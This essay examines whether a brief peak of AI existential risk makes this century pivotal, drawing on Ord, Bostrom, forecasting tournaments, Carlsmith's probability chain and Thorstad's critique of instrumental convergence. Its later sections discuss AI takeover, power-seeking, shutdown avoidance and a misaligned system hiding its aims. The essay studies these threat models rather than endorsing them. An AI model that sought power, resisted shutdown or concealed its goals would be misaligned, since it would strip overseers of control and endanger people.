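# Does a short peak of AI extinction risk make this century pivotal?

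## What is the argument that an AI risk peak makes this century pivotal?

Some philosophers and forecasters expect very powerful artificial intelligence to create a short period of exceptional risk that humanity will lose its whole future. They also expect that if humanity gets through this period, the risk will fall to almost nothing and stay there. They therefore conclude that this century, when they think such AI will probably arrive, matters far more than the centuries on either side of it. Derek Parfit and Carl Sagan reached versions of this conclusion in the 1980s and 1990s while considering war, asteroids and the settlement of space, and later writers made AI the main focus.

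### The terms

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of an existential risk as one whose bad outcome, an existential catastrophe, would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. By this definition, Bostrom says, a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be a horror but not an existential catastrophe, because humanity could eventually recover. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), counts human extinction, a worldwide collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia that nobody can escape. Extinction alone would be a poor definition because it omits the other two cases. It would also include the heat death of the universe, which, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, will eventually end humanity whatever anyone does,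 so only premature extinction should count.

Per-century risk, written r, is the probability of an existential catastrophe in a given century, provided humanity has survived until then. Ord puts it at about one in a hundred for the twentieth century and about one in six for this one. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) defines total risk as the cumulative probability of a catastrophe over time. Total risk can become very high even when the risk in each century seems survivable. If the risk were one in six every century, humanity would have a slightly less than even chance of lasting four centuries and about a 16% chance of lasting ten.

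Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, a note for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser writes that people who read this definition usually imagine much too small a change. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The change in these measures after the industrial revolution was much larger than any change caused by the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

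Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. It is aligned if it does what its legitimate overseers intend or value. Ord argues that humans control the rest of the world because of their mental abilities, and that if machines come to exceed those abilities, they will hold the position humans hold now. He concludes that people have to learn how to fit the machines' goals to human interests before the machines become more powerful than humans. Otherwise there may be an AI takeover, in which humans permanently lose control over the future to AI systems, whether or not they also die out.

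The encyclopedia entry *Time of perils* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the time of perils as a hypothetical period of unusually high existential risk. The argument about AI also depends on the period being limited and on much lower risk following for those who survive it. The post-peril risk, written r_l, is the per-century risk that remains afterward.

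### From Parfit and Sagan to Bostrom and Ord

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. As David Thorstad retells the case in *High risk, low reward*, the 99% war would be a great tragedy, but extinction would be many times worse because an unthinkable number of future lives would also be lost. Parfit also wrote in *Reasons and Persons* that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In *On What Matters* (2011), he used the now-familiar phrase "the hinge of history". He added that if people acted wisely over the next few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period and could then spread through the galaxy.

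Parfit did little to defend this. According to MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, Parfit's books assert it without argument, and he gave only one argument for it, in a 2015 talk. That argument, which does not involve AI, is that one disaster, such as a large asteroid impact, can wipe out a species that lives on a single planet, so the danger should ease once people live on several.

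The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Sagan (1994), in *Pale Blue Dot*. He listed technologies that had made humans a danger to themselves, and compared when each was invented with when people recognized its harm. Nuclear weapons appeared in 1945, but scientists did not understand the global consequences of a nuclear war until 1983. Chemists developed CFCs, a family of refrigerants, in the 1920s and 1930s, but the damage to the ozone layer came to light only in 1974. Sagan inferred from these gaps that other dangers, perhaps worse ones, probably remained unnoticed. He imagined the same history on many planets. A species discovers science, acquires enormous powers almost at once, and then either limits their use and passes safely through "the time of perils", or perishes.

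Sagan linked the danger to the way out of it. The technology that first let a species destroy itself also let it leave its planet, and the two capacities arrived within a few centuries of each other. Someone who visited Earth at a random moment would have less than a 1 in 10 million chance of arriving in those centuries. "Our leverage on the future is high just now", he wrote. He thought humanity's short-term prospects were worse than a neutral observer would guess, but that its long-term prospects were better if it survived the short term.

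He also saw that a remedy can itself be dangerous, because anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push a harmless one towards it. He thought such misuse was more likely than a natural impact over the next century or so, and advised waiting for better political institutions before building the technology to deflect asteroids.

In Bostrom's version of the argument, superintelligence plays the role that spaceflight played in Sagan's. In the abstract of his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he described it as the most important invention anyone would ever make. He reasoned that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to take that risk at some point. Once it exists, however, it could help to reduce or remove other existential risks, such as wars fought with advanced nanotechnology. This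 reasoning already contains the AI version of the time of perils, in which humanity probably cannot avoid a dangerous step forever but could afterwards use superintelligence to protect itself.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) proposed a mechanism for this risk. An AI that can improve its own intelligence also becomes better at making further improvements. MacAskill attributes to Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky the view that such a system might surpass the combined intelligence of all humanity within days or weeks. It could then determine what happens to humanity and to every resource within its reach. Bostrom wrote that dealing with superintelligence is probably the last challenge humanity will ever face, whether it succeeds or fails.

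Ord dates the perilous period, which he calls the Precipice, from the first atomic explosion. He traces it to a gap between humanity's power, which grows fast, and its wisdom, which hardly grows. If the gap keeps widening, he expects the risk to rise each century. He concludes that the Precipice will end within a few centuries, in either safety or catastrophe, because humanity could not survive many centuries of such risk.

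Ord's reasoning shows that very high risk cannot last long while humans survive. It does not show that the period ends in safety, because "one way or the other" includes humanity destroying itself. Ord thinks humanity will probably survive because people caused these risks and can therefore act against them, but that is a claim about what people can do rather than what they will do.

### Two worldviews, and how AI joins them

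MacAskill finds two worldviews behind these writings, and either could lead someone to think that we live at the most important time in history. Both assume that most of the value at stake lies in the very distant future.

On the Time of Perils view, the present is special because the risk of extinction is unusually high. Humanity can now wipe itself out with new weapons and engineered pathogens. Within a few centuries, people will either have become wise enough to manage these dangers or have spread to other planets, and civilisation will be less fragile.

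On the Value Lock-In view, the present is special because someone will soon invent a technology that lets the people or machines then in charge preserve their values indefinitely, and so steer everything that comes after. The usual candidate is greater-than-human AI. What is at stake is whose values are preserved, so a lock-in could be momentous even if nobody were in danger of dying, for example if a government gained the means to stay in power forever.

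A person could hold either view and reject the other. The AI argument is distinctive because it ties both the peril and the lock-in to one event, the building of a superintelligence. If the superintelligence is misaligned, humans die or lose control and its goals determine the future, so the peril and the lock-in are the same disaster. If it is aligned, its overseers have an agent that can detect and stop other threats, including those from other AI systems, and can keep doing so. In that case, a good lock-in ends the peril. In Sagan's account, the danger and the way out also come from the same technology, but in the AI argument they come from the same machine.

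The Time of Perils view needs a reason to expect risk to fall and stay low. People who think risk is high now usually blame new technology, and Thorstad observes that future technology will probably be far more powerful, so by their own reasoning risk should rise. Lock-in offers a reason for it to fall instead, because a system that keeps its aims indefinitely can keep a policy of protection indefinitely. The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in the EA Forum entry, gives the example of AI police systems that could enforce a treaty against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Aligned AI is one of seven reasons he gives for expecting risk to approach zero within a few centuries. Others include cheap, ubiquitous detection of pathogens and supply chains small enough to regrow after a disaster.

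A civilisation could lock in cruelty, or values that make it careless about survival, so lock-in alone doesn't imply low risk. The argument also needs the premise that the lasting system will try to prevent existential threats and be good at it.

### The argument step by step

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. The risk of existential catastrophe is high while humanity goes through the transition to transformative AI.
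2. The transition is short.
3. If humanity fails, the failure is permanent.
4. If humanity succeeds, risk falls to a very low level and stays there for a very long time.
5. People alive now can change the odds of success.
6. Therefore this century matters far more than others.

**High risk (premise 1).** Ord attributes more than half of his one-in-six risk estimate to AI, which he gives a one in ten chance over the next hundred years, according to the review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Anyone who thinks AI poses little danger will reject this premise, but a critic of the argument can accept it. Thorstad grants a 20% risk per century for the sake of discussion and objects to later premises.

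**A short transition (premise 2).** Supporters disagree about how long the dangerous period would last. Ord allows a small number of centuries, whereas on Bostrom's account the decisive step might take weeks. If extinction risk is 20% per century, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving a period that lasts one century, a 33% chance if it lasts five and about a 1% chance if it lasts twenty. Over twenty centuries, making a single century safer hardly changes the chance of reaching the safe period that follows. Supporters therefore have to say when the danger ends as well as when it starts. A prolonged contest among many AI systems would threaten this premise even if the first systems were aligned.

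**Permanent failure (premise 3).** Human extinction would almost certainly be permanent. It is less clear that an AI takeover would be a permanent failure. Humans might lose control for good while something of value survives, or the machines that displace them might go on to fight each other and change. A takeover is an existential catastrophe only if it destroys most of the future's potential value, and showing that it would requires an argument about the machines' goals and how long those goals would last.

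**Lasting safety (premise 4).** Ord calls this condition existential security. *What is existential security?*, an EA Forum essay that collects his remarks, quotes him describing a place where risk "is low and stays low". If humanity cut the risk from one in six to 1% per century and held it there, it could still expect to last only about another 100 centuries, a twentieth of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead started at 1% and shrank by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be a little over 90%. A constant risk would also provide existential security if it were tiny. The essay's example is a risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year, which adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

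The AI argument therefore requires a world that is much more than moderately safe, though not one with zero risk. Its supporters have to explain why aligned AI would make the world that safe.

This is also where supporters disagree most. Ord relies chiefly on prudence, patience and better institutions to lower the risk, Sagan relied on expansion into space, and Bostrom, in an early paper, relied on the superintelligence itself. Thorstad judges that none of growing wisdom, economic growth or space settlement would lower risk far enough or soon enough. In a footnote, he sets aside the AI route because it raises conceptual and empirical questions too difficult for one paper. His careful case against the time of perils therefore does not address the version in which AI ends it. Supporters of that version still have to show that an aligned system could keep the peace, would be allowed to, and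 would not itself go wrong over a very long time.

**Power to change the odds (premise 5).** High risk gives people a reason to act only if they can do something about it. If they could not, MacAskill remarks, the Time of Perils view would be of historical interest only. He distinguishes a pivotal time from an influential one with the case of a hunter-gatherer who has a chance to shape the whole human future but no way of knowing it. That moment is pivotal because so much of the future depends on it, but it is not influential, because nobody living then could deliberately use resources to improve the future. The people who warn about AI believe they are better placed, since they know roughly what the danger is and can fund research, write rules or slow development. A sceptic may reply that they understand the danger too poorly for their efforts to help reliably.

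**The comparison with other centuries (the conclusion, 6).** Parfit spoke of the next few centuries. The AI argument narrows this to one, which is harder to defend. Defending that claim requires showing that the stakes, and the chance to affect them, are much greater now than at other times, not just that the stakes are very high now. MacAskill, who takes both worldviews seriously, thinks it quite unlikely that people today are among the most influential who will ever live, largely because so many people may come later and may know so much more. Someone could accept every premise about risk and still agree with him.

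### Four shapes that risk could take

The easiest way to see whether the premises about risk are consistent is to draw per-century risk as a curve over time. Risk could be low in every century, be high in every century, rise to a high level and stay there, or rise and then fall. The table uses illustrative numbers, not forecasts, to show humanity's chance of surviving the next 100 centuries under each curve. The last column shows that chance if people now eliminate this century's risk and change nothing else.

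| Shape | Illustrative risk | Chance of surviving 100 centuries | The same chance with no risk this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | 0.01% in every century | 99.00% | 99.01% |
| Always high | 20% in every century | about 1 in 5 billion | about 1 in 4 billion |
| Rising and staying high | 20% this century, 30% in each later one | less than 1 in a trillion | less than 1 in a trillion |
| Rising, then falling | 20% this century, 0.01% in each later one | 79.21% | 99.01% |

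If extinction risk is always low, humanity probably has a long future, but this century isn't especially important to securing it. People today have little risk to remove, and people in any later century could do about as much by removing the risk they face.

If extinction risk is high in every century, eliminating it in this one achieves very little, because humanity faces the same odds in the next century and the one after that. As MacAskill notes, humanity then can't expect a very long future, so the main reason for placing such enormous value on reducing the risk no longer applies. People who worry about extinction overlook this case most often, because it feels as though a more dangerous world must make reducing the danger more important.

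The argument is weaker still if risk rises and stays high, because later centuries would then be at least as dangerous as this one. If people in a later century could permanently reduce the risk, that century would have a stronger claim to being pivotal. Ord himself forecasts lasting high risk if humanity does not change its behavior, and it is the natural guess for anyone who thinks that more powerful technology means more danger.

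Only the last curve supports the argument. Removing this century's risk raises the chance of surviving 100 centuries by almost 20 percentage points, because nearly all the risk in that span falls in this century. No later generation within the 100 centuries could gain nearly as much by making its own century safe. Over a far longer future, even a risk of 0.01% per century would add up, so the risk after the peak would have to keep falling, or be much smaller still, for this century to hold most of the total. The peak also has to fall in this century. If transformative AI arrives in 2350, the same curve shifts later and makes the twenty-fourth century pivotal, and people today matter mainly for what they pass on to it.

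Up to the present, a risk curve that rises and stays high can be identical to one that rises and then falls. Ord's estimate of one in six fits both. Better estimates of the danger from AI in the coming decades would help settle whether risk is high, but they could not alone show whether it would later fall. That depends on what the world would be like after the transition, which no one has experienced directly.

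## How high is extinction risk now, and how much of it comes from AI?

A peak requires risk to be higher now than it was before. We can estimate the earlier level from humanity's past. For about 200,000 years, people faced asteroids, volcanic eruptions and disease but had no technology that could kill everyone.

### The risk before modern technology

Humanity has never gone extinct, so researchers cannot observe how often it happens. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) instead used how long humans have survived to estimate an upper limit on the risk from nature. They assumed that this risk has a constant annual rate, μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). They then looked for values of μ that would make surviving this long implausible.

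If the natural extinction risk were 1 in 14,000 per year, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the annual risk is almost certainly below the first figure and probably below the second. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the second figure to 1 in 870,000. Over a century, these three upper limits come to about 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and the true risk could be well below all of them. Unlike a list of known hazards, this method also covers undiscovered natural dangers.

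Humanity's long survival could mislead us about natural risk, because people today would look back on the same unbroken record even if nature had been very dangerous and humanity very lucky. To estimate this bias, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled a step, such as the origin of language or science, after which humans can study their own past. The step could come early or late. In a very dangerous world, most of the humans who reached it would have reached it early, before something killed them, so they would look back on a short record. A long record is therefore still evidence of low risk. In the simplest model, the bias raises the upper bounds on natural extinction risk by less than a factor of two, however slowly the step usually comes.

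The bias is severe only if the step takes a long and almost fixed time, say 195,000 years. All observers would then find a record at least that long, and they could infer nothing about the risk from it. The paper rejects this possibility because it requires near certainty that no humans could have developed faster. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Other species are a further check because their survival has little to do with whether humans exist to study it. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains about one mass extinction every 30 million years.

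More importantly, the bound applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, so it can't rule out a high risk from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious bound.

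Ord, a co-author of that paper, estimated in *The Precipice* that all natural risks together have about a one in ten thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. His estimate for unaligned AI was one in ten, a thousand times higher. A long record of survival constrains the estimate of natural risk, but the AI estimate is Ord's own judgement, made in 2020, with no such record to constrain it.

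### Extinction, takeover and lesser catastrophes

Ord's figures cover permanent collapse and inescapable dystopia as well as extinction. Other estimates of the risk from AI cover different outcomes, which is partly why the numbers differ.

The review *Extinction of the human species* explains that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. A disaster that killed 90% of humanity would still leave more than 800 million people alive.

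An AI takeover could kill everyone or leave most people alive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems took over, about half of the people then living would die in expectation, and humanity would have about a 25% chance of going extinct. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. If he is right, a 20% chance of takeover means a 5% chance of extinction and a 15% chance of a takeover that humanity survives, which may or may not be as final as extinction.

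Some studies use the word "catastrophic" for much smaller events. *Prioritizing risks from AI* surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10%. But an outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold in 2005. The study gives reasons to worry about AI, but its estimates can't be compared with Ord's one in ten.

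### What forecasters and AI researchers expect

The most careful attempt to collect forecasts of extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. Participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively.

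The organisers distinguished extinction from lesser disasters. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the tournament's researchers, defines a "catastrophe" as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The table gives the median forecasts. Those for all causes come from the organisers' summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In the AI rows, the experts are AI specialists.

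| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Even the superforecasters' 1% estimate of extinction risk is about a hundred times Ord's estimate for natural risks, so someone who trusts the more optimistic group should still believe that risk has risen a great deal. The two groups disagree about how much it has risen, and they disagree most about AI, where the experts' estimate of extinction risk is eight times the superforecasters'.

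*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Their disagreement therefore doesn't come from one group never having heard the other's case.

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the 38 shorter-term tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025. On AI, though, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that participants had underestimated progress, the superforecasters most of all. Language models scored much higher than predicted on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%, since anyone who expected slow progress had less reason to expect danger this century. It doesn't show that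 the experts' figure is right, because predicting test scores is very different from predicting extinction.

Surveys of AI researchers include many more people but require less work from each. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest, conducted in autumn 2023. It received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those invited. Randomly chosen groups answered different versions of the main question. One group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Another gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome.

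These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to that outcome, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. It was probably higher because mentioning loss of control brought a vivid danger to mind. If a few words can double the median, neither number should be treated as a measurement. The wording also combined extinction with disempowerment, so the survey can't show how many researchers expect humanity to die out. It does show that the worry is common among people who build AI. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

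The newest expert panel considered catastrophe rather than extinction. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about events in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. It also asked for forecasts that assumed either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work in the rapid one. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress.

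This panel also gives the clearest estimate of AI's share of the risk. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the risk of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100 and attributes about two-thirds of it to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30%. Some respondents objected that the division is artificial, because AI will play a part in almost any future disaster. If a terrorist used an AI model to engineer a pandemic, for example, it could be counted under either AI or pandemics.

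In its other answers, the panel gave larger disasters much lower probabilities. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median for an event that killed a tenth of humanity by then was 5%, even if progress was rapid. Forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting.

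### Warnings from people who build AI

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, said publicly that there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within ten years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that he was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused leading AI developers of "gambling with our lives". Ord had given AI about the same probability over a century, for a broader set of outcomes, so Hubinger's estimate implies a yearly risk about ten times as high.

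The estimate concerns systems that don't exist yet. According to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger rated the risk from existing models as low but worried about rapid advances and AI that improves itself. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, suggested that some of these messages could be marketing by companies about to sell shares.

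That suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why people with no shares to sell give similar figures. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 and puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10–20%. Selection is probably a bigger problem than marketing. People who think AI could kill everyone are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so a high estimate from a safety team is weaker evidence than the same estimate from a random sample of AI researchers. Axios also notes that inside AI companies "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

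Several of the best-known warnings about AI aren't estimates of extinction risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes other than extinction. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects humans to permanently lose control of superintelligence if developers build it without more robust alignment, and adds that most people "could die" if that happens.

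*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in November 2026 more than 1,000 people, including Nobel, Turing Award and Fields Medal winners, signed a statement criticising the risks Anthropic takes in developing AI. The signatures show that serious scientists share the concern, but we can't estimate the probability of the risk from the number of signatures.

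### Carlsmith's chain of probabilities

Most of these figures are single guesses, which makes it hard to see where two people disagree. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to fix this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by breaking the danger into six steps and estimating the probability of each, given that the earlier ones have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps |
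|---|---|
| Powerful AI systems that plan and act become possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows into the full disempowerment of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

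Multiplying the six gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10%.

The breakdown makes the estimate easier to revise. Someone who now thinks such systems will almost certainly be possible by 2070 can replace 65% with 100%, which raises the total to about 8% if the other steps stay the same. Someone who thinks companies will solve alignment can lower the probability of the third step.

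Multiplying the probabilities of six steps also means that modest errors in the same direction produce a large error in the total. If every step had a probability of 50%, the total would be 1.6%, and if every step had 80%, it would be 26%. People may also estimate a later step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The fifth step, full disempowerment, seems unlikely when considered alone. It seems more likely in a world where alignment has already proved hard, companies have deployed misaligned systems anyway, and some of those systems are already seeking power. Anyone who doesn't imagine that world will probably put the step's probability too low.

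Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad routes to catastrophe, in which humans either lose control of AI or use it as a weapon. Carlsmith's total covers only loss of control, so it should be lower than an estimate of the risk from AI as a whole.

### Would AI systems seek that much power?

The third and fourth steps depend on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would find many of the same things useful, such as money, resources and staying switched on. If so, AI systems might seek power whatever their goals were. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) argues that the usual defences of this idea don't support a version strong enough for the argument to work.

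Thorstad accepts that power would help an agent achieve many goals, but this doesn't mean the agent will pursue it, because agents usually care about several things at once. He remarks that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. And an agent that does pursue power may want only a little. Anyone defending a forecast of catastrophe has to show that many AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

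A common argument for high AI risk is that training will give AI systems the wrong goals. In one real example, researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that some misalignment would not be surprising but need not be dangerous. For example, a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned. He also doubts that failures in simple agents will carry over to systems that have learned from a vast range of human writing. When he asked OpenAI's model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

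This is the weakest part of Thorstad's case. The exchange shows that the model could recognise the right answer, but an agent can know what people consider wrong and do it anyway. Thorstad himself points out that a system that wanted to disempower humans would have good reason not to admit it. So a refusal in conversation is poor evidence about what a much more capable system would do when it could gain real power.

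His criticism of the mathematical defence is stronger. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) studied an idealised agent that moves between states of the world, each of which carries a reward. They proved that under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, the agent does better by going where it can still reach more states. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so under most shuffles the agent does better by avoiding it.

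Thorstad asks what would happen if designers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent could move between these states but never leave the network. Dreamland contains more states than the alternatives, so by the same theorem most reward functions would favour going there. Either real agents would behave like this, which gives designers an easy way to make them safe, or they would see that Dreamland is just another form of shutdown, in which case counting states is a bad way to predict what they will do.

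He adds that training does not shuffle rewards at random. There are many more ways to harm an old woman at a crossing than to help her across, but a decent person's preference for helping isn't luck, because it depends on how their values formed. The theorem doesn't cover how training forms an AI system's values, so it can't show that dangerous values are likely.

The best reply is that Thorstad attacks a much stronger claim than Carlsmith's argument requires. Thorstad asks for proof that a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic power, but Carlsmith's fourth step requires only that some misaligned systems do. Very few humans want to rule the world, as Thorstad says, but a few have tried, and other people's decency didn't always stop them. Whether well-behaved AI systems could stop a badly behaved one is a fair question, but it belongs to the fifth step.

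Carlsmith's probabilities also already allow for some doubt. If Thorstad's objections persuaded someone to halve both the third and fourth probabilities, the total would fall from about 5% to about 1.3%, which is still more than a hundred times Ord's figure for all natural risks over a century. To bring AI risk down to the natural level, a critic would need positive evidence that powerful systems will be safe. Thorstad shows that some well-known arguments for danger fail, but this doesn't provide that evidence. He is right, however, that anyone who claims a probability as high as 10% needs a better argument than the theorem.

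### Does the danger decline within this century?

The 2026 expert panel forecast several dates, which gives a rough idea of how the risk changes over time. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. This implies a risk of about 0.2% per year between 2030 and 2050, and about 0.1% per year in the second half of the century. The time of perils hypothesis requires a much steeper fall than this halving. If the risk then stayed at 0.1% per year, every later century would carry a risk of about 10%.

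This is weak evidence against a sharp peak. The figures concern the death of a tenth of humanity rather than extinction, and combining the medians of separate questions produces a curve that may not match any single expert's view. Some experts may expect the danger to end in 2060 while others expect it to continue indefinitely.

The panel's and the tournament's forecasts stop in 2100, and Hubinger's stops in 2036. These forecasts give good reason to think that extinction risk is far above its natural level and that AI accounts for much of the increase. None estimates the risk in the twenty-second century if humanity survives this one.

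## Would extinction or an AI takeover settle the long-run future?

People who think this century is pivotal often believe that the transition to powerful AI will decide the long-run future, whether the result is extinction, an AI takeover or a safe transition. On this view, any of these outcomes would leave little to be decided in later centuries.

The claim confuses two senses in which the future can be open, namely that humans still control it and that it is unpredictable. An event can end one without ending the other. An AI takeover would by definition end human control, but it would make the future predictable only if the AI systems' later behaviour were predictable.

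### Measuring how open the future is

Long-run variance is how widely the possible values of the long-term future are spread, given what people know at a particular time. As in statistics, variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. A future certain to be wonderful has zero variance, and so does one certain to be terrible, so the measure doesn't show whether the prospects are good.

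Let V be the value of the future and let B be the branch that history takes, which could be extinction, AI takeover or human survival. The variance then splits into two parts:

Var(V) = Var(E[V | B]) + E[Var(V | B)]

The first part is the variance between branches, which is large when their average values are far apart. Learning which branch history has taken removes this part. The second part is the variance within branches, which is the average uncertainty that remains after learning the branch.

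The numbers in this table are invented. Zero stands for an empty universe and 100 for roughly the best future that humanity could achieve.

| Branch | Probability | Mean value | Standard deviation | Variance left if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI takeover | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Human survival | 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 1,600 |

A takeover that kills everyone belongs in the second row, because the AI systems survive. "Extinction" covers only disasters, such as a pandemic, that leave no AI civilisation behind.

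The mean value of the future is 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 41. The variance between branches is 0.1 × 41² + 0.1 × 31² + 0.8 × 9² = 329, and the variance within them is 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.8 × 1,600 = 1,290. The total variance is 1,619, so learning which branch occurs removes about a fifth of it on average.

The branches differ widely around that average. With these numbers, extinction would remove all of the variance and a takeover would remove 94% of it, but survival would remove only about 1%, from 1,619 to 1,600. Survival would settle much more if it came with a lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. If the standard deviation among futures in which humans survive were 10 instead of 40, the total variance would be 419, and learning which branch occurs would remove 79% of it on average. The result therefore depends mostly on how much those futures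 differ from one another.

### How much do surviving futures differ?

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. If he is right, those two dangers account for less than a sixth of today's variance, and about two-thirds of it will remain in 2100.

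The other events he has in mind include one country or group gaining power over all the rest, rulers who never age, the design of new beings with chosen values, and the division of space among its first settlers. He also expects that advanced AI could enforce a constitution or treaty indefinitely. Any of these could affect the long-run future without freezing society in one state. If the United States or China came to dominate the world after someone built aligned superintelligence, the winner's system of government might change beyond recognition over the following centuries, but which country won could still affect where civilisation eventually ends up.

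Past upheaval is compatible with later stability. Empires, religions and moral codes have kept replacing one another, but history may still settle down. MacAskill compares it to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in a single slot. People lost control of the future partly because they died and could not choose their successors' values, and new technology may remove both limits. The comparison doesn't show that history will settle down in the next hundred years. For that, MacAskill assumes that human-level AI is reasonably likely within our lifetimes and would drive an explosion of new technology. His "about a third" is a personal judgement that rests on this assumption, and anyone who expects slower progress should expect a smaller fall.

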